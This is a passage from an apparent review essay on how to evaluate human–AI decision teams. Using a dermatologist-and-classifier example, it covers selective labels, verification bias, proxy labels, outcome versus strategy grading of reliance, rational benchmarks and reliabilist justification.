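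The classifier was right in 24 of the 40 disagreements, or 60 percent. But the clinic has labels only for the first row, where the classifier was right in 8 of 20, or 40 percent, so from its records she appears right to overrule the classifier. The classifier's 16 other correct warnings are missing from those records because she dismissed each one and then had no reason to check.

If the clinic assumes nothing about the 20 missing labels, it can only give a range for how often the classifier was right. The classifier was right in at least 8 of the 40 disagreements (20 percent) if all its dismissed warnings were false, and in at most 28 (70 percent) if all were correct.

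Filling the gaps with results from similar lesions that she did biopsy could introduce errors, since she may have left a lesion alone because of something that is not in the data, such as how it felt to the touch. Two lesions with identical entries would then not be alike. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this problem for judges who know more than the recorded facts. For some ways of scoring errors, it derives ranges like the one above. To get a single figure, it must assume that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a label exists is unrelated to what the label would be. It also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. The second assumption fails in the clinic if she never biopsies a lesion she considers benign.

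Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 70. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all on record. An analyst can have an algorithm rank these 90 by risk and remove the 20 it rates riskiest, leaving 70. If fewer of these 70 failed to return to court than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm is better than the strict judge at choosing which additional defendants to detain. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it needs a lenient judge and comparable caseloads.

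When a model determines which cases get labels, each version affects the data used to test the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who publishes a model, accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and sees outcomes only for those accepted. Publishing the model may also change how people behave; loan applicants, for example, may close a credit card because they have heard that doing so helps. The lender's records then show how one model did with the applicants it accepted, which may be a poor guide to how another model would do with the rest.

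### A supervisor who learns only when she acts

The dismissed warnings also affect what the dermatologist herself can learn. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) built a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine over a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The machine is either "better" or "worse". The supervisor knows how accurate each type would be but not which type she has, and she starts with some degree of belief that it is the better one.

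In each case, the decision-maker has her own impression and the machine's recommendation. She combines them by Bayes' rule, giving the recommendation more weight the more she believes in the machine, and acts if the probability that action is needed is high enough. She finds out whether action was needed, and updates her belief about the machine, only if she acts. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

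To illustrate the model, suppose the better machine detects 90 percent of malignant lesions and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of benign ones. The worse machine detects 70 percent and raises a false alarm for 20 percent. The supervisor detects 80 percent and raises a false alarm for 15 percent. She orders a biopsy if her answer and the machine's together make malignancy at least as likely as it was before she had them. When they disagree, she therefore sides with the machine if she is more than about 69 percent sure that it is the better type, and with herself if she is less than 24 percent sure. In between, she orders a biopsy if either of them suspects cancer.

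Now suppose she is confident in the machine and follows it. She biopsies only the lesions that it calls malignant, so she sees its correct alarms and its false alarms. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, which cuts them in half. It therefore takes almost three correct alarms to make up for one false one. The table gives what she sees and what she does not see in 1,000 cases:

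| In 1,000 cases | Better machine, 10% malignant | Worse machine, 50% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms (seen) | 90 | 350 |
| False alarms (seen) | 90 | 100 |
| Missed cancers (not seen) | 10 | 150 |
| Benign lesions it correctly cleared (not seen) | 810 | 400 |
| Her belief that it is the better type | Falls | Rises |

In both columns, her belief moves in the wrong direction. On average, the logarithm of her odds changes in each case by

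$$q\,d\,\log\frac{d_B}{d_W} + (1-q)\,f\,\log\frac{f_B}{f_W}$$

where $q$ is the share of cases that need action, $d$ and $f$ are the detection rate and false-alarm rate of the machine she has, and the subscripts refer to the better and the worse type. The first term is positive and the second negative. If action is rarely needed, false alarms outweigh correct ones even for an excellent machine. The break-even point is at $q$ = 23 percent for the better machine in this example and at 44 percent for the worse one.

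Below the first of these points, a supervisor with the better machine doubts it forever. Following it erodes her belief in it until she starts to overrule it and act on her own impression. She then biopsies every lesion she finds suspicious, whatever the machine's answer, so she also sees cancers it missed and benign lesions it correctly cleared. The better machine does well on this fair test, so her belief recovers and she follows it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends. Above the break-even point, she eventually becomes certain, correctly, that the machine is better.

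With the worse machine, the danger comes instead when action is needed often. If action is needed in less than 44 percent of cases, she is certain to discover that the machine is worse. If it is needed more often, the outcome depends on chance. While she trusts herself, the evidence counts against the machine, and she may reject it for good. But after a lucky run of correct alarms, she may come to trust it so much that she no longer acts on any case it clears. She then doesn't see the 150 cancers it misses, while its 350 correct alarms keep increasing her trust, so she relies on the worse machine permanently.

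De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a supervisor who mistrusts the machine and gives extra weight to its errors. In the example with 50 percent malignant lesions, a little mistrust helps her. If she counts each error at least about 1.3 times, she will always reject the worse machine, and as long as the factor is no more than about 2, she will still accept the better one. But when 10 percent are malignant, a factor above about 1.8 makes her give up on the better machine altogether.

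The supervisor can avoid both failures by also learning from the cases in which she did not act. She does not know the truth in those cases, but she knows her own answer and the machine's. With 10 percent malignant lesions, the better machine raises 180 alarms per 1,000 cases and the worse one 250, so a low alarm rate is evidence in a machine's favour, even without further biopsies. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that someone who makes full use of the unverified cases always ends up with the right belief. She can even discount these cases somewhat, and in the example a little over half their proper weight is enough.

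That is close to the advice the two researchers gave in public. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from their business school, Gurkan calls for learning with machines "constantly, not just selectively", and says that people lack opportunities to learn from a machine unless they always consider its advice. Another of their results supports a silent trial, in which the supervisor makes all decisions by herself and only afterwards compares the machine's answers with the truth in the cases where she acted. Her belief then always converges on the right answer, but during the trial she makes no use of a machine that may decide better than she does.

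The argument is purely mathematical, and it assumes that supervisors know the exact error rates of two possible machines. Real supervisors don't, so they would learn less from counting alarms. But they may eventually hear about some of their missed cases, which the argument doesn't allow for. In MASAI, for example, the interval cancers are labels for women whom nobody recalled. The model still explains why long experience with an AI system is weak evidence that a person has judged it correctly.

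### Proxies and disputed answers

When no label will ever arrive, teams often use a substitute, or proxy, like the listing prices in the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime but has data only on arrests. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways such a proxy can differ from the outcome the decision-maker cares about. A team can do well on the proxy and badly on the outcome.

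In medicine, a treatment decision can make the true outcome impossible to observe. If doctors conclude that a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will not recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses experts' judgments of how such patients would have fared, but it does not offer one corrected set of labels for all patients. That seems wise, because the experts are also forecasting, and a model that agrees with them may only reproduce their pessimism.

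As a simple example, suppose the clinic cannot biopsy its lesions and uses a specialist's opinion as a proxy for the true label. The specialist is right about 90 percent of lesions, the classifier about 80 and the dermatologist about 70, and their errors are independent. The classifier matches the specialist when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of cases. The dermatologist matches the specialist in 66 percent. Both look worse than they are, and the classifier's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8.

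This calculation assumes that there is a right answer that the specialist sometimes misses. For borderline lesions, experienced pathologists can disagree about the same tissue, and then it may be unclear what the classifier's 80 percent would mean.

### Accuracy from agreement

A score against a proxy is the rate at which two fallible sources agree. Three sources give three such rates, one for each pair, and under certain conditions these can be used to calculate each source's accuracy without any labels.

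Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the accuracies of three sources that answer a yes-or-no question with independent errors. As in the calculation for the specialist, the agreement rate of sources 1 and 2 is

$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the equations for $a_{12}$ and $a_{13}$ and dividing by the one for $a_{23}$ removes $p_2$ and $p_3$:

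$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

In the clinic, the specialist is source 1, the classifier source 2 and the dermatologist source 3. The agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and so $p_1$ = 0.9. The corresponding formulas give 0.8 for the classifier and 0.7 for the dermatologist, so the clinic has recovered all three accuracies only by comparing answers.

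Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating doctors' error rates when they give conflicting reports on the same patients and the true answers are unknown. It handles more than two possible answers and estimates a separate rate for each kind of error. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and the error rates from the current answers, until neither changes. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement rates between classifiers to estimate their accuracy, and looked for ways to relax the assumption that their errors are independent when there are more than three classifiers.

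That assumption fails if the classifier reads the patient's file along with the photograph and the file contains the specialist's opinion. Suppose the classifier is still right about 80 percent of lesions but now repeats 7 out of every 10 of the specialist's errors, up from the 2 it shared by chance. Its agreement with the specialist rises from 0.74 to 0.84, and the other two agreement rates stay the same. The formula now estimates an accuracy of about 0.98 for the specialist and 0.86 for the classifier, while its estimate for the dermatologist falls to 0.67. The two sources with shared errors look more accurate than before and the independent one less so, although no one's actual accuracy has changed.

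Sources can make the same errors without copying each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. If three sources are each right on 95 percent of easy lesions and 65 percent of hard ones, and half the lesions are hard, each has an accuracy of 80 percent. Any two of them agree in 72.5 percent of cases, which gives an estimated accuracy of 83.5 percent under the formula. A clinic that used three AI models as its sources would run a larger risk of shared errors, because Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks' errors were much more consistent with each other than with people's.

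The formula is also unreliable with small samples. With 100 lesions, a true agreement rate of 0.62 could easily come out as 0.57 by chance, and the formula would then give the specialist an accuracy of 102 percent. Nor can the formula distinguish accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, since three sources that are mostly wrong agree just as often, so one has to assume that the sources are better than chance.

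Most human–AI teams have only two members, which is too few for the method to work even with perfect data. An agreement rate of 0.62 between the dermatologist and the classifier gives one equation, $(2p_2-1)(2p_3-1) = 0.24$, with two unknowns, their accuracies $p_2$ and $p_3$. Accuracies of 80 and 70 percent satisfy it, but so do 70 and 80, 74.5 for both, and 100 and 62, so the rate does not even show which partner is more accurate.

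If the clinic can obtain a few labels and wants to know who is better, it should label disagreements, since only these separate the two scores. Suppose that it can do 100 biopsies and that the classifier is right in 63 percent of disagreements. If it picks 100 disagreements at random, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is small enough to show that the classifier is ahead. If it picks 100 lesions at random, only about 38 of them will be disagreements, and the margin of 15 points will be too wide to show that. (To estimate how accurate each partner is, it would need labels for some of the agreed cases as well.) Choosing at random also avoids the problem of selective labels, because it includes warnings that the dermatologist would have dismissed. But it may not be acceptable in a clinic. A bank can grant a few loans at random and bear the losses, but a doctor can hardly remove tissue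 from patients just to compare two scores.

Even if the clinic could estimate the accuracies perfectly, they would still be averages over all its lesions, sharp photographs and dark ones alike.

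## Can a decision to rely on the AI be right if its answer turns out wrong?

A dermatologist examines a sharp photograph of a lesion and thinks the lesion is benign, but the classifier rates it malignant. In the clinic's test, the classifier was right in 18 of the 20 disagreements over sharp photographs, so she follows it and orders a biopsy. The biopsy shows that the lesion is benign.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to grade her decision. Under outcome grading, following the AI is appropriate only if its answer proves right, so she relied on it too much. Under strategy grading, following the AI is appropriate if it could be expected to do better than the human. She had a 90 percent chance of being right by following the classifier and a 10 percent chance otherwise, so her decision was appropriate despite the biopsy result.

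Most research judges a decision to rely on the AI by its outcome. The ratios RAIR and RSR depend on this approach, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) still describes the human's task as following the AI's recommendations "if and only if these recommendations are correct". Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of the final decisions.

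### Objections to outcome grading

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome, because nobody could then tell whether it was appropriate until the result was in. They ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. They also describe two loan applications with identical entries and the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the loan officer should have followed the AI on one application and not on the other, although nothing distinguished them.

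Trying to satisfy the outcome standard can make decisions worse. Suppose a colleague worries about relying too much on the classifier, so she rejects its answer in 2 of the 20 sharp disagreements, chosen at random. On average, she is right in 18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 16.4 of them, compared with 18 for someone who follows it every time. But her RSR in these cases rises from 0 to 10 percent, because she now sometimes rejects the classifier when it is wrong. (Her RAIR falls from 100 to 90 percent.)

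Grading decisions by their outcomes can also point to the wrong remedy, as Guo and colleagues argue in their 2024 work on the rational baseline. Suppose a classifier is right in 24 of its 38 disagreements with a dermatologist, and she follows it in 27 of them, chosen at random. On average, she makes about 10 errors by following it and 7 by rejecting it, so following it too often looks like her bigger problem. Yet she gets only about 21 disagreements right, and she would get 24 right if she followed it every time.

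Fok and Weld's last example concerns an image task with 1,000 possible classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time, Blake 50 percent and the AI 10 percent. The AI explains its answers so well that both people can always tell whether it is correct. They accept its correct answers and otherwise solve the task themselves, so their expected accuracies are

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

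Both teams score almost perfectly when their reliance on the AI is graded by outcome, but one team is right 82 percent of the time and the other 55 percent. When Blake rejects a wrong answer from the AI and then gives a different wrong answer, the rejection still counts as appropriate.

In this example, Avery and Blake also make the best possible choice between themselves and the AI every time, so their reliance is perfect under strategy grading too. The example therefore supports strategy grading less than it may seem to, and it shows that neither kind of reliance measures how well the team performs. Schoeffer and colleagues make the related point that people can fall short of the outcome standard and still improve on the AI. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and a person overrides all 3 errors and 1 correct answer, she has rejected good advice once, but the team is right 9 times.

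### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, even though the physician had the same information in both versions.

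Across all the matched cases in this experiment, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. In almost half of the pairs, students gave both versions the same rating, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the heart operation scenarios with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, though the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

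In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, which used monetary gambles, people rated the thinking behind a choice more highly if the rejected option had turned out badly. This effect can bias anyone who reviews the work of a human–AI team, because the correct label also shows whether the rejected partner was right.

Baron and Hershey, however, accept outcomes as evidence when the reviewer lacks information that the decision-maker had, or when someone can learn from a series of similar decisions. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a dermatologist overrides the classifier because of bad light or at random. Two-thirds of her overrides should be correct in the first case, and 37 percent in the second. A single correct override multiplies the odds of the first explanation by only 1.8, but 12 correct and 6 mistaken overrides multiply them by about 27. Judging decisions by their outcomes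 is therefore much more defensible for a long record than for a single decision.

### What the decision-maker could have known

Strategy grading requires deciding what information the expectation should be based on, a question Fok and Weld raise themselves. If it is based only on past accuracy, the dermatologist should follow the classifier even on a dark photograph, but if she may also use features of the case, she should keep her own answer there. Fok and Weld compare using such features to the way experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. A person can also take the AI's answer into account, for example by accepting every positive result from a system that rarely raises false alarms and checking only the negative ones.

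The verdict also depends on whose expectation is used. If it is the dermatologist's own, she could pass by being overconfident. Someone who wrongly believes she is right 95 percent of the time will find every override reasonable. Fok and Weld acknowledge that strategy-graded reliance may not improve a team's performance if people misjudge how accurate they are relative to the AI.

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using the expectations of their imaginary rational decision-maker, who knows how likely each partner is to be right given everything the real person sees. The rational decision-maker's expected score, $R$, is the rational benchmark. A real person's shortfall from $R$ consists of reliance loss, which comes from how often the person follows the AI, and discrimination loss, which comes from the cases in which the person follows it.

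To separate these losses, Guo and colleagues define reliance as a probability over many cases. It is the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's:

$$\gamma = P(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{the two answers differ})$$

They then ask how well the rational decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the cases. Call this score $R^m$, the person's actual score $B$, and the score of the better partner alone $R_{\varnothing}$. The losses are

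$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_{\varnothing}}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_{\varnothing}}$$

Suppose another dermatologist at the clinic follows the classifier in 26 of the 38 disagreements and scores 82, and that the light is the only useful cue:

| Decision-maker | Follows on sharp photographs | Follows on dark photographs | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
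| Always follows the classifier ($R_{\varnothing}$) | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 80 |
| The dermatologist ($B$) | 17 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 82 |
| Best choice of 26 disagreements ($R^m$) | 20 of 20 | 6 of 18 | 84 |
| Rational benchmark ($R$) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 86 |

She follows the classifier in 68 percent of disagreements, when the best share is 53 percent, and so loses 2 of the 6 points that separate the benchmark from the classifier alone. She loses another 2 because she sometimes rejects the classifier on sharp photographs while following it on dark ones, so each loss is one third of the gap. Measuring losses in points also keeps harmless deviations from looking serious. If both partners were equally likely to be right in every case, any value of $\gamma$ would give the same score, so following the AI too often would lose no points.

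### Reanalysing published experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three existing data sets. One came from a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own score. An experiment like this can hardly produce complementary performance, however well people use the advice. Still, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, though the two groups had similar reliance losses.

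The second data set came from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams achieved CTP with every type of explanation. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations did not help further because they led people to rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved little.

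In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to relying on the AI the right amount, without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on it.

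These results depend on how the researchers estimate the benchmark. The obvious method is to group past cases that looked the same to the decision-maker and choose the partner that was right more often in each group. But if every case is unique, each group contains one case, so the imaginary decision-maker picks whoever turned out to be right, and the researchers are again grading decisions by their outcomes.

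In the clinic, this would raise the benchmark from 86 to 94. The same dermatologist's reliance loss would fall to 14 percent and her discrimination loss would rise to 71 percent, without any change in what she did. The method can therefore exaggerate the kind of loss that Guo and colleagues found in the law school questions. They recognise that it gives only an upper bound, and calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on held-out data. They used the upper bound for their main results but report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

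### Information that nobody used

A high discrimination loss does not show what the person overlooked. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much a particular piece of information could add to decisions that people have already made. Let $D$ be those decisions and $V$ the information, such as the light or the AI's prediction. Its complementary value is

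$$ACIV(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

Here $R(D)$ is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who knows only the decisions, and $R(D \cup V)$ is her expected score if she also knows $V$. This comparison assumes that any information people used affected their decisions. A difference near zero means that the information is useless for the task or that people already use it fully.

For the dermatologist who scored 82, let $V$ be the light together with the two original answers. A rational decision-maker who knew $V$ and the final answers would switch to the classifier's answer in the 3 sharp cases where she rejected it, and to her original answer in the 9 dark cases where she followed the classifier. This would raise the score to 86, so the unused information is worth 4 more correct answers per 100 lesions. Its value is zero for the dermatologist who consistently watched the light, because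 she already scores 86.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the value separately for each thing a person might see. In this example, the information would correct a net 3 of the 18 disagreements over dark photographs, but only 1 of the 20 over sharp ones. A training course for this dermatologist should therefore concentrate on dark photographs.

By this measure, the AI's predictions in an experiment on detecting faked videos contained about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, and the judgments of people working alone contained about 15 percent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final judgments still contained only about 30 percent. Considering whether a face flickered could also have improved people's judgments more than the AI's predictions.

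It is less certain that a high complementary value predicts a better team. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. That model's complementary value was 4.61 percentage points of error, against 2.00 for the other. With its help, participants reduced their error by 6.24 points on average, compared with 5.96 for those who used the other model.

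Even this small advantage seems to come entirely from one of the three displays, which highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. With that display, the reductions were 6.94 points for the model with more complementary information and 5.31 for the other. If the overall averages weight the three displays equally, the model with less complementary information did slightly better under the other two, with a reduction of about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. People may not benefit from extra information in an AI's answer unless something shows them where it is.

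### Does the benchmark help at decision time?

Guo and colleagues criticise researchers for scoring decisions by their eventual accuracy instead of comparing them with the best anyone could have done with the information available at the time. Their benchmark makes that comparison, but calculating it still requires outcomes. Their 2024 paper describes an imaginary study in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants, first alone and then with an AI. Each of the 4,000 records contains the defendant's profile, both recommendations, the final decision and whether the defendant was later arrested again. Without the rearrest data, nobody could work out how often the person or the AI was right in a given kind of case. The 2025 calculations also require outcomes.

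A reviewer needs the patient's biopsy to grade the dermatologist's decision by its outcome, but needs biopsies from earlier patients like this one to grade her strategy. With enough of those, the reviewer could grade her decision the same evening. The grade would still come after she had decided, and a high benchmark shows only that someone could have chosen well. The estimate behind the benchmark, of how often the classifier is right in disagreements like this one, would help her if she had it before deciding.

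The benchmark also uses only what the clinic records. If the dermatologist overrides the classifier on a sharp photograph because the lesion feels hard, and nobody writes this down, a reviewer will count a sensible decision as a mistake. Including her first answer among the signals helps somewhat, since it may reflect what she felt. The problem hardly arises in an online experiment, where everything relevant is on the screen.

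### Measuring behaviour from logs

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes to evaluate teams from the traces that people leave when they use an AI system, such as whether they accept an answer, change their own or refer the case to someone else. A clinic could log such events immediately. The aim is to find out whether people are ready to work with the AI, including whether they notice its failures and recover from them. But most of Lee's measures also use the correct answer. The table applies some of them to the dermatologist who watched the light, with her solo answers as her first answers:

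| Measure | What it counts | Her result | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Errors where at least one partner was right | 8 of 100 | Yes |
| Accept-on-wrong | Final answers that match the AI when it is wrong | 8 of 20 | Yes |
| Changed-to-wrong | Correct first answers that she changed to wrong ones | 2 of 100 | Yes |
| Reliance slope | Acceptance rate when the AI is right minus the rate when it is wrong | 93% − 40% = 53 points | Yes |
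| Changed | First answers that she changed | 20 of 100 | No |
| Intervention latency | Average time taken to accept or override | From the log | No |

The measures that need labels also grade decisions by their outcomes. This dermatologist makes the best use of the light in every disagreement, but she still has a regret of 8 percent and accepts 40 percent of the classifier's wrong answers, 8 in all. In 6 of those cases, she had already misjudged the lesion in the same way before she saw the classifier's answer. In the other 2, the photograph was sharp and following the classifier was the better bet.

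When labels are late or expensive, Lee suggests collecting them for a sample of cases or tracking substitutes such as disagreements and referrals. The clinic could take rising disagreement as a sign that something has changed, but could not tell from it which partner had become less reliable.

Lee also describes calibration cards for people learning to use an AI. These are short summaries of when to trust it and when to double-check it. A card that lists dark photographs as a reason to double-check the classifier would be more useful to the dermatologist than any figure in the table, because she could apply it to the next patient. The clinic would need labelled cases to write the card, and she would still have to judge whether those cases resembled the lesion in front of her.

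## What does a team's track record justify believing about its next answer?

Suppose a dermatologist working with a classifier tells a patient that her lesion is benign. The patient did not see how the two reached this answer and cannot check it, but she knows that the team was right in 92 percent of its past cases. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a good record can justify her in accepting the answer. This is their reply to an objection they raise themselves, that team metrics cannot guide a decision.

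### Reliabilism

Their argument starts from process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1970s. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, partly because it explains how justification relates to truth.

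In an example from *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable. He does not have to know how counting works, or even that it is reliable. If he miscounted once, his belief could be false but still justified. In this respect reliabilism resembles strategy grading, which can approve of a decision that turns out badly.

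Durán and Formanek apply reliabilism to computer simulations and call their view computational reliabilism. A simulation has too many steps for anyone to go through, so nobody can justify its result the way a mathematician justifies a theorem, by checking the proof. They argue that a person is still justified in believing the result if they believe it because a reliable computational process produced it.

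Someone still has to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four sources of such reasons that Durán and Formanek suggest: verification and validation of the program, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and the kinds of errors a system makes. The second is fit with scientific standards, including whether the labels and inputs suit the question. The third is social practices, such as audits and expert debate, through which people find and correct faults.

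Durán uses a notorious face classifier to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that it ranked a random "criminal" above a random "non-criminal" in about 95 percent of pairs. (Durán incorrectly takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95 percent of the time.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 percent. The original network had therefore probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, though not necessarily one related to crime. Durán considers the network unreliable and compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well from a false picture of their motion.

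Reliability in his sense is therefore more than a past success rate. *Beyond transparency* (2025), the preprint of the chapter, adopts a definition from the philosopher William Alston, on which a reliable instrument would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases". Whether an instrument counts as reliable then depends largely on which range is appropriate.

### The team as a process

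Ferrario and colleagues apply computational reliabilism to the human and the AI together. The process whose reliability matters is the interaction between the human and the AI under a fixed protocol, and each diagnosis is one run of it. A third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in believing that the team's answer is adequate for the task if and only if a reliable interaction produced it.

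Past complementarity belongs to the first family of evidence. If a team has repeatedly beaten both its members, either of them working alone would have been less reliable, which suggests that the protocol adds something. CTP can then remain an ex-post metric that nobody needs to calculate for the new case, because the justification comes from the reliability of the process, and past results are evidence of that reliability. The evidence is strong if the gain is large enough to matter in practice, lasts through updates and changes in the mix of cases, and does not overburden the people who produce it.

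A team can be reliable without achieving complementary team performance (CTP), since no team can beat a perfect AI. Two weak partners can also achieve CTP and still be wrong in many cases. An overall gain can hide a loss for some patients. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 percent of 900 lesions on light skin and 80 percent of 100 lesions on dark skin, while the team is right on 93 and 70 percent. The team gives 907 correct answers and the classifier 890. If the dermatologist alone scores below 907, the team achieves CTP, even though patients with dark skin would have done better with the classifier alone.

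A reliable team may also have good reasons not to pursue complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory where Clarice, a certified examiner, compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. A speaker-recognition tool gives her a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recorded features are if the suspect is the caller than if someone else is. The laboratory has validated the tool only for recordings that meet certain conditions, such as a minimum length and no strong voice disguise.

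Within those conditions, Clarice and the tool usually agree, so together they perform only slightly better than the better of the two alone. Each extra round of comparison takes time, and she must document it well enough to defend it in court. The laboratory therefore accepts complementarity where it takes little extra work but does not aim for it. Its findings are reliable mainly because of the third family of evidence, including peer review, proficiency tests, version control and rules for when not to use the tool. The example is invented, so it illustrates the position but does not test it.

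To decide when a gain is worth its cost, Ferrario and colleagues define the net gain as

$$\Delta^{net} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

where $\Delta$ is the complementarity effect, $c$ is the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution will accept. The dermatologist who watched the light got 6 more lesions right than the classifier. If that took her 300 extra minutes, she prevented one error for every 50 minutes. A clinic that demands at least one per 60 minutes would find a net gain of 6 − 300/60 = 1. A busier clinic that demands one per 30 minutes would find 6 − 300/30 = −4, and would prefer to follow the classifier.

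### The checklist

Patients and regulators rarely see how a team works, so Ferrario and colleagues propose a minimum list of what its designers should document. The table condenses their 14 items into ten rows and adds a last column on whether each item could help someone treat two cases differently.

| What to document | Family of evidence | Could it separate two cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and conditions for abstaining | Standards, practices | Yes, if one case is out of scope |
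| Protocol, including how to handle disagreements | Performance, practices | Only by sending some cases for further review |
| Users' training and knowledge of failure modes | Practices | Yes, if they recognise a failure mode in time |
| Losses of human, AI and team; CTP; size and stability of the gain | Performance | No |
| Cost of working together, and whether the gain justifies it | Performance, practices | No |
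| How the team communicates uncertainty and when it triggers review | Performance, standards | Yes |
| Why the labels and inputs suit the purpose | Standards | No |
| Updates, monitoring and responsibility | Practices | No |
| Results for subgroups | Performance | Yes, if the cases are in different subgroups |
| Choice of fairness criterion; fairness audits | Standards, practices | No |

A patient can use every row to judge whether the team deserves her confidence. To help the dermatologist choose an answer, a row must contain information about conditions she can recognise in the case, and the row with CTP does not.

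### The human inside the team

The argument from reliability justifies too much in the dermatologist's case. The classifier rates the lesion benign, she thinks it is malignant, and she has to give the patient one answer. The protocol specifies how she consults the classifier but leaves the choice to her. If she follows it, either answer will come from the same reliable interaction, so the patient would be justified in believing whichever one she gave. The record also gives her no reason to treat a sharp photograph differently from a dark one, since both cases are runs of the same process.

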